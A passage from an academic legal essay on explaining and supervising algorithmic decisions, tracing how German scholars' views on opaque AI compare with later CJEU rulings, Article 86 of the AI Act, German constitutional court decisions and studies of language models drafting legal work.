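Martini lists the selection of applicants among the areas that may need stricter rules. In his overview of typical applications, he rules out only two instruments for it, licensing before use and liability without fault. The employer would therefore have to disclose that it uses the software, keep logs, give the authority access and explain a rejection. The duty to explain would be a major change, because even the German equal treatment statute does not generally require private employers to give reasons.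 He is especially concerned about a product that dominates recruitment in a whole sector, since its maker would have a hold over applicants similar to that of a credit agency over borrowers.

Wischmeyer would probably begin by examining the system. The men may have been better qualified on average, so the gap between 100 recommended men and 60 recommended women does not prove discrimination. An expert could remove one criterion, such as the hours worked in the previous job, and run the same applications again. If the software then recommended 82 men and 78 women, that criterion would account for most of the gap. None of the 940 rejected women could discover this from an explanation of her own case. They would benefit from the test only if an authority ran it and a labour court understood it.

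The applicants' weak position would be decisive for Hoffmann-Riem. They cannot choose the employer's software and may not know it exists, so a voluntary promise of fairness is not enough. A declaration under Martini's code would not help them much either, because people who need a job can rarely boycott an employer.

Rademacher would ask which person kept using the software after the first signs of a problem. He would also consider the standard for a human recruiter too lenient for the software, since one program can repeat the same mistake with far more people. He points out that German data protection law already contains a criminal provision that, together with Article 22, could apply to some unlawful automated decisions, but he doubts that it is precise enough to survive constitutional review.

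The case also poses a problem for the supervisory structure, because it concerns both personal data and discrimination. Martini noted that in 2019 the data protection authorities lacked expertise in equal treatment law and the Anti-Discrimination Agency lacked expertise in data protection. His support unit could run the test with the missing criterion for either of them. The legislature would still have to decide which of the two may order the employer to stop using the software.

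## What later scholars and courts made of his claims

Rademacher's essay in Eifert's volume cites Wischmeyer in at least eight footnotes, so it shows well which of his ideas another public lawyer could use. Rademacher, who is Wischmeyer's co-editor, reads him sympathetically but uses his ideas selectively.

### Rademacher's use of Wischmeyer in 2020

Rademacher fully accepts Wischmeyer's starting point. He cites him on the familiar black boxes of companies, animals and people, and quotes his finding that AI requires no entirely new structures of responsibility. He then sorts the existing instruments into five groups: bans on a technology or a use, substantive rules, institutions and procedures, liability, and sanctions. This approach depends on Wischmeyer's finding, because the existing instruments would be of little help if AI required new ones.

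On labelling duties, he builds on Wischmeyer's demand that operators disclose when people are dealing with software, and points out that the GDPR already requires this more widely than many assume, through Articles 13 to 15 and the safeguards in Article 22. He adds that an operator can label the machine's part in a decision only if somebody can separate it from the human part in everyday work, before anything has gone wrong. That is hard if an official reads a software summary of a file and then writes the letter herself.

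The citation on supervision matters less, because Rademacher refers to Wischmeyer's chapter in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* mainly for bringing together the strands of the discussion. On public procurement, he takes an instrument from an essay by Wischmeyer on policing and uses it for his own purpose, to give supervisors technical knowledge early. He also considers staff working for the state inside private IT firms, and software developed by the authorities themselves, though he thinks the latter is realistic only to a limited extent.

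Rademacher reads section 39 more narrowly than Wischmeyer does and is more cautious about research into explainable AI, which Wischmeyer wants regulation to encourage. Rademacher expects explainable AI tools to automate part of the work of answering for a decision, but warns that their explanations can lead users to trust a computer's result without good reason. If he is right, an explanation may make an official less likely to notice a mistake.

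### Later books on secrecy and data protection

Two doctoral theses address the same problems from the perspective of private law and data protection. Linhart (2023), in *Information aus der Blackbox*, examines how companies can keep trained neural networks secret despite growing transparency duties. She sees transparency as limited because a comprehensible explanation may be technically difficult or even impossible, and because disclosure may destroy a trade secret.

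Linhart distinguishes four ways of presenting the information in a network, namely as machine code, as source code with the learned weights, as a description, graph or formula, and through the tools of explainable AI. For each, she examines the transparency duties and the protection of secrets. She proposes graded transparency that treats public and private recipients separately. This fits Wischmeyer's view that operators can disclose more or less depending on the purpose, and makes it more precise. For example, an expert authority can use the information in a file with millions of weights, but a rejected borrower cannot.

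Schäufler's *Regulierung von Systemen Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die DSGVO* (2024) studies systems that profile people and use the profiles, for instance to grant credit or set prices. Like Wischmeyer, she discusses humans as black boxes before turning to what is new about machines. She also treats the GDPR as a means of regulating AI, with a long chapter on its transparency principle, and ends by discussing reforms and rules for machine learning outside data protection law.

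At most, these parallels show that others agreed with Wischmeyer, not that he influenced them. By 2020 the comparison between opaque machines and opaque people was common, as Rademacher's essay shows, and graded disclosure is an obvious way to deal with trade secrets. Linhart mentions Martini first in connection with the unease about opaque systems.

### The Court of Justice and the right to explanation

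Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have gone against Wischmeyer's rejection of a right to explanation. The CJEU (2023) dealt with Article 22 in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret the provision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

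The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that this would leave her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score had been calculated. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision if it plays a determining role in granting credit. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

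The judgment left open whether the scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), the German court in Wiesbaden still had to examine whether the Federal Data Protection Act provides a suitable exception. Its judges had serious doubts, because the Act regulates only the use of a score, not its creation.

The case also bears on Wischmeyer's preference for authorities and courts. The data protection authority of Hesse had rejected the woman's complaint, and SCHUFA argued that judges could check only whether the authority had handled it properly. The CJEU insisted on full judicial review. Wischmeyer can welcome that ruling, since he wants courts that can judge such systems. But the matter reached a court only because the woman pursued her own claims to access and erasure after the authority found nothing to object to. If supervision had relied on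 official initiative alone, the case could have ended with the authority's refusal.

The CJEU recognised the right itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When asked for the logic involved, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had fulfilled its duty, even though the agency had supplied nothing new.

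The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions another way to explain the result, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed it.

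In 2020, Wischmeyer described the reach of Article 15 as limited, but the court has since read it more broadly. The judgment confirms his argument that a complete list of factors may be accurate and still useless to the recipient. He took this as a reason to doubt the right, but the court concluded that the recipient must be given a better explanation.

His claim that explanations may be impossible remains partly untested. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had asked for the formula, the customer's value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. Somebody could evidently write these down, so the case did not involve a network whose result even experts cannot reconstruct. The press release's method might also work for such a network, because an operator can change the input and run the system again without understanding the computation. If the customer would have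 passed with a different address, she has something to contest. The method is much less useful for the traveller facing iBorderCtrl, because it is hard to say what a relevantly different face would be.

The case also shows why an individual right needs to be backed by an institution. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, because it suggested very good credit standing while the actual profile treated the customer as unable to pay €10 a month. She could hardly have proved this from the explanation alone. If a company invokes trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Martini had proposed confidential disclosure to an authority, and Wischmeyer had called for expert reviewers, so the ruling partly matches both positions.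 However, the CJEU almost never cites academic writing in its judgments, and the overlap is not evidence that it followed either scholar.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right, which applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that a company or authority bases on the output of a high-risk AI system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

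Article 86 fills much of the gap that Martini had criticised in the word "solely", because a person can have a claim even if a human took the final decision. The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and lie detection by border authorities. The article does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, other EU or national law may provide exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

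An authority can fulfil most of this duty even if the system is opaque. It could tell the iBorderCtrl traveller that the guard relied on the detector, how much weight the guard gave the result and which other facts mattered. It would not have to identify the facial movement that produced the score. Wischmeyer's objection therefore no longer works as an argument against any such right, but it still helps to explain why the right is so modest. Martini's demand for an explanation of a decision's basic structure is closer to the wording of the law.

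If German scholars influenced the Act, they most plausibly did so through the Data Ethics Commission, on which both men sat. In his essay in Eifert's volume, Wischmeyer writes that the European Commission, in its White Paper of February 2020, a forerunner of the Act, agreed in principle with the Data Ethics Commission's approach to regulating algorithms. This is better evidence of influence than similar wording. But the Data Ethics Commission's report was a joint work, so its recommendations cannot be attributed to Wischmeyer alone.

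### The Federal Constitutional Court on cameras and police software

The German cases matter more for system-level review. In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a speeding fine after the authority had refused to give the driver measurement data that were not in the case file (*2 BvR 1616/18*). The court accepted that authorities and judges may normally rely on a standardised measuring procedure without examining every reading from scratch. But it upheld the driver's complaint because the right to a fair trial includes access to existing information that is connected with the charge and relevant to the defence. The driver can then look for errors that the authority had no reason to suspect.

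The decision takes a middle course between the Saarland ruling and Wischmeyer's criticism of it. General tests are enough to begin with, as he would want, but the person may still check the individual result. The decision did not settle whether the state must create data that a device never stored. In 2023 the court dismissed a complaint on that point and left the question open, without endorsing Wischmeyer's position or rejecting the Saarland judges' view. This gap is serious for AI, because a right to existing records does little for people if an authority can buy a system that keeps none.

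In February 2023, the same court declared unconstitutional provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to analyse stored personal data automatically. The provisions set no sufficient threshold for such a serious intrusion. According to the court, the seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the permitted methods. Learning systems can make it especially serious, because people may find it increasingly hard to follow their results and the state may lose control over them. A legislature can make the intrusion less serious by excluding such systems.

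Like Wischmeyer, the court leaves the choice to legislators. But he asks whether testing and supervision can make up for opacity, whereas the court counts opacity as part of the harm that a statute must justify. A police force could therefore have a thoroughly tested system and still lack a sufficient legal basis for using it. The case concerned the right to control one's personal data, however, and the court did not decide what reasons an authority must give to someone the software has flagged.

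### Machine-written legal reasons

Of Wischmeyer's claims, his judgment that machines could at most handle trivial legal cases has held up worst. He qualified it in the same essay in Eifert's volume, noting that software could already, at least under laboratory conditions, analyse standard contract clauses faster and more accurately than lawyers in some instances. He attributed the remaining difficulty mainly to legal argument, which he considered something of a black box. In his view, the technology reached its limit almost exactly where legal method in the proper sense began.

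By 2025, language models had moved well beyond that point. Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues randomly assigned American law students to complete six legal tasks with a reasoning model, an AI legal research tool or no AI (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2025). Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students markedly more productive in five of the six tasks. The gains were especially large in complex work such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. The reasoning model deepened the analysis but also invented some material.

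The experiment tested students working with AI on tasks from American practice, so it does not show that a model can write a German administrative decision alone. But analysing a complaint is not a trivial case in Wischmeyer's sense, and the reasoning model used dates from 2024 and is far behind the systems of late 2026. His estimate of the technology is out of date and is no longer a good reason to keep machines away from difficult legal texts.

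Wischmeyer doubted that an authority may leave a contested legal question to a system at all. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) shows why good drafting does not remove that doubt. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, which did sway the judges. Instructing the model to behave more like a human judge did not change these results.

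How strictly to follow precedent is a contested legal question, and no parliament or court had chosen the model's approach. Some readers will prefer that approach, and they may be right, but an authority that adopted the model's drafts would also adopt the approach, probably without noticing.

German law still makes the authority responsible for the choice, however well the software writes. Wischmeyer reports a reading of section 39 under which the authority must actually have acted on the reasons it gives. On that reading, a flawless machine-written text could fail the test if the official who signed it had never considered its arguments.
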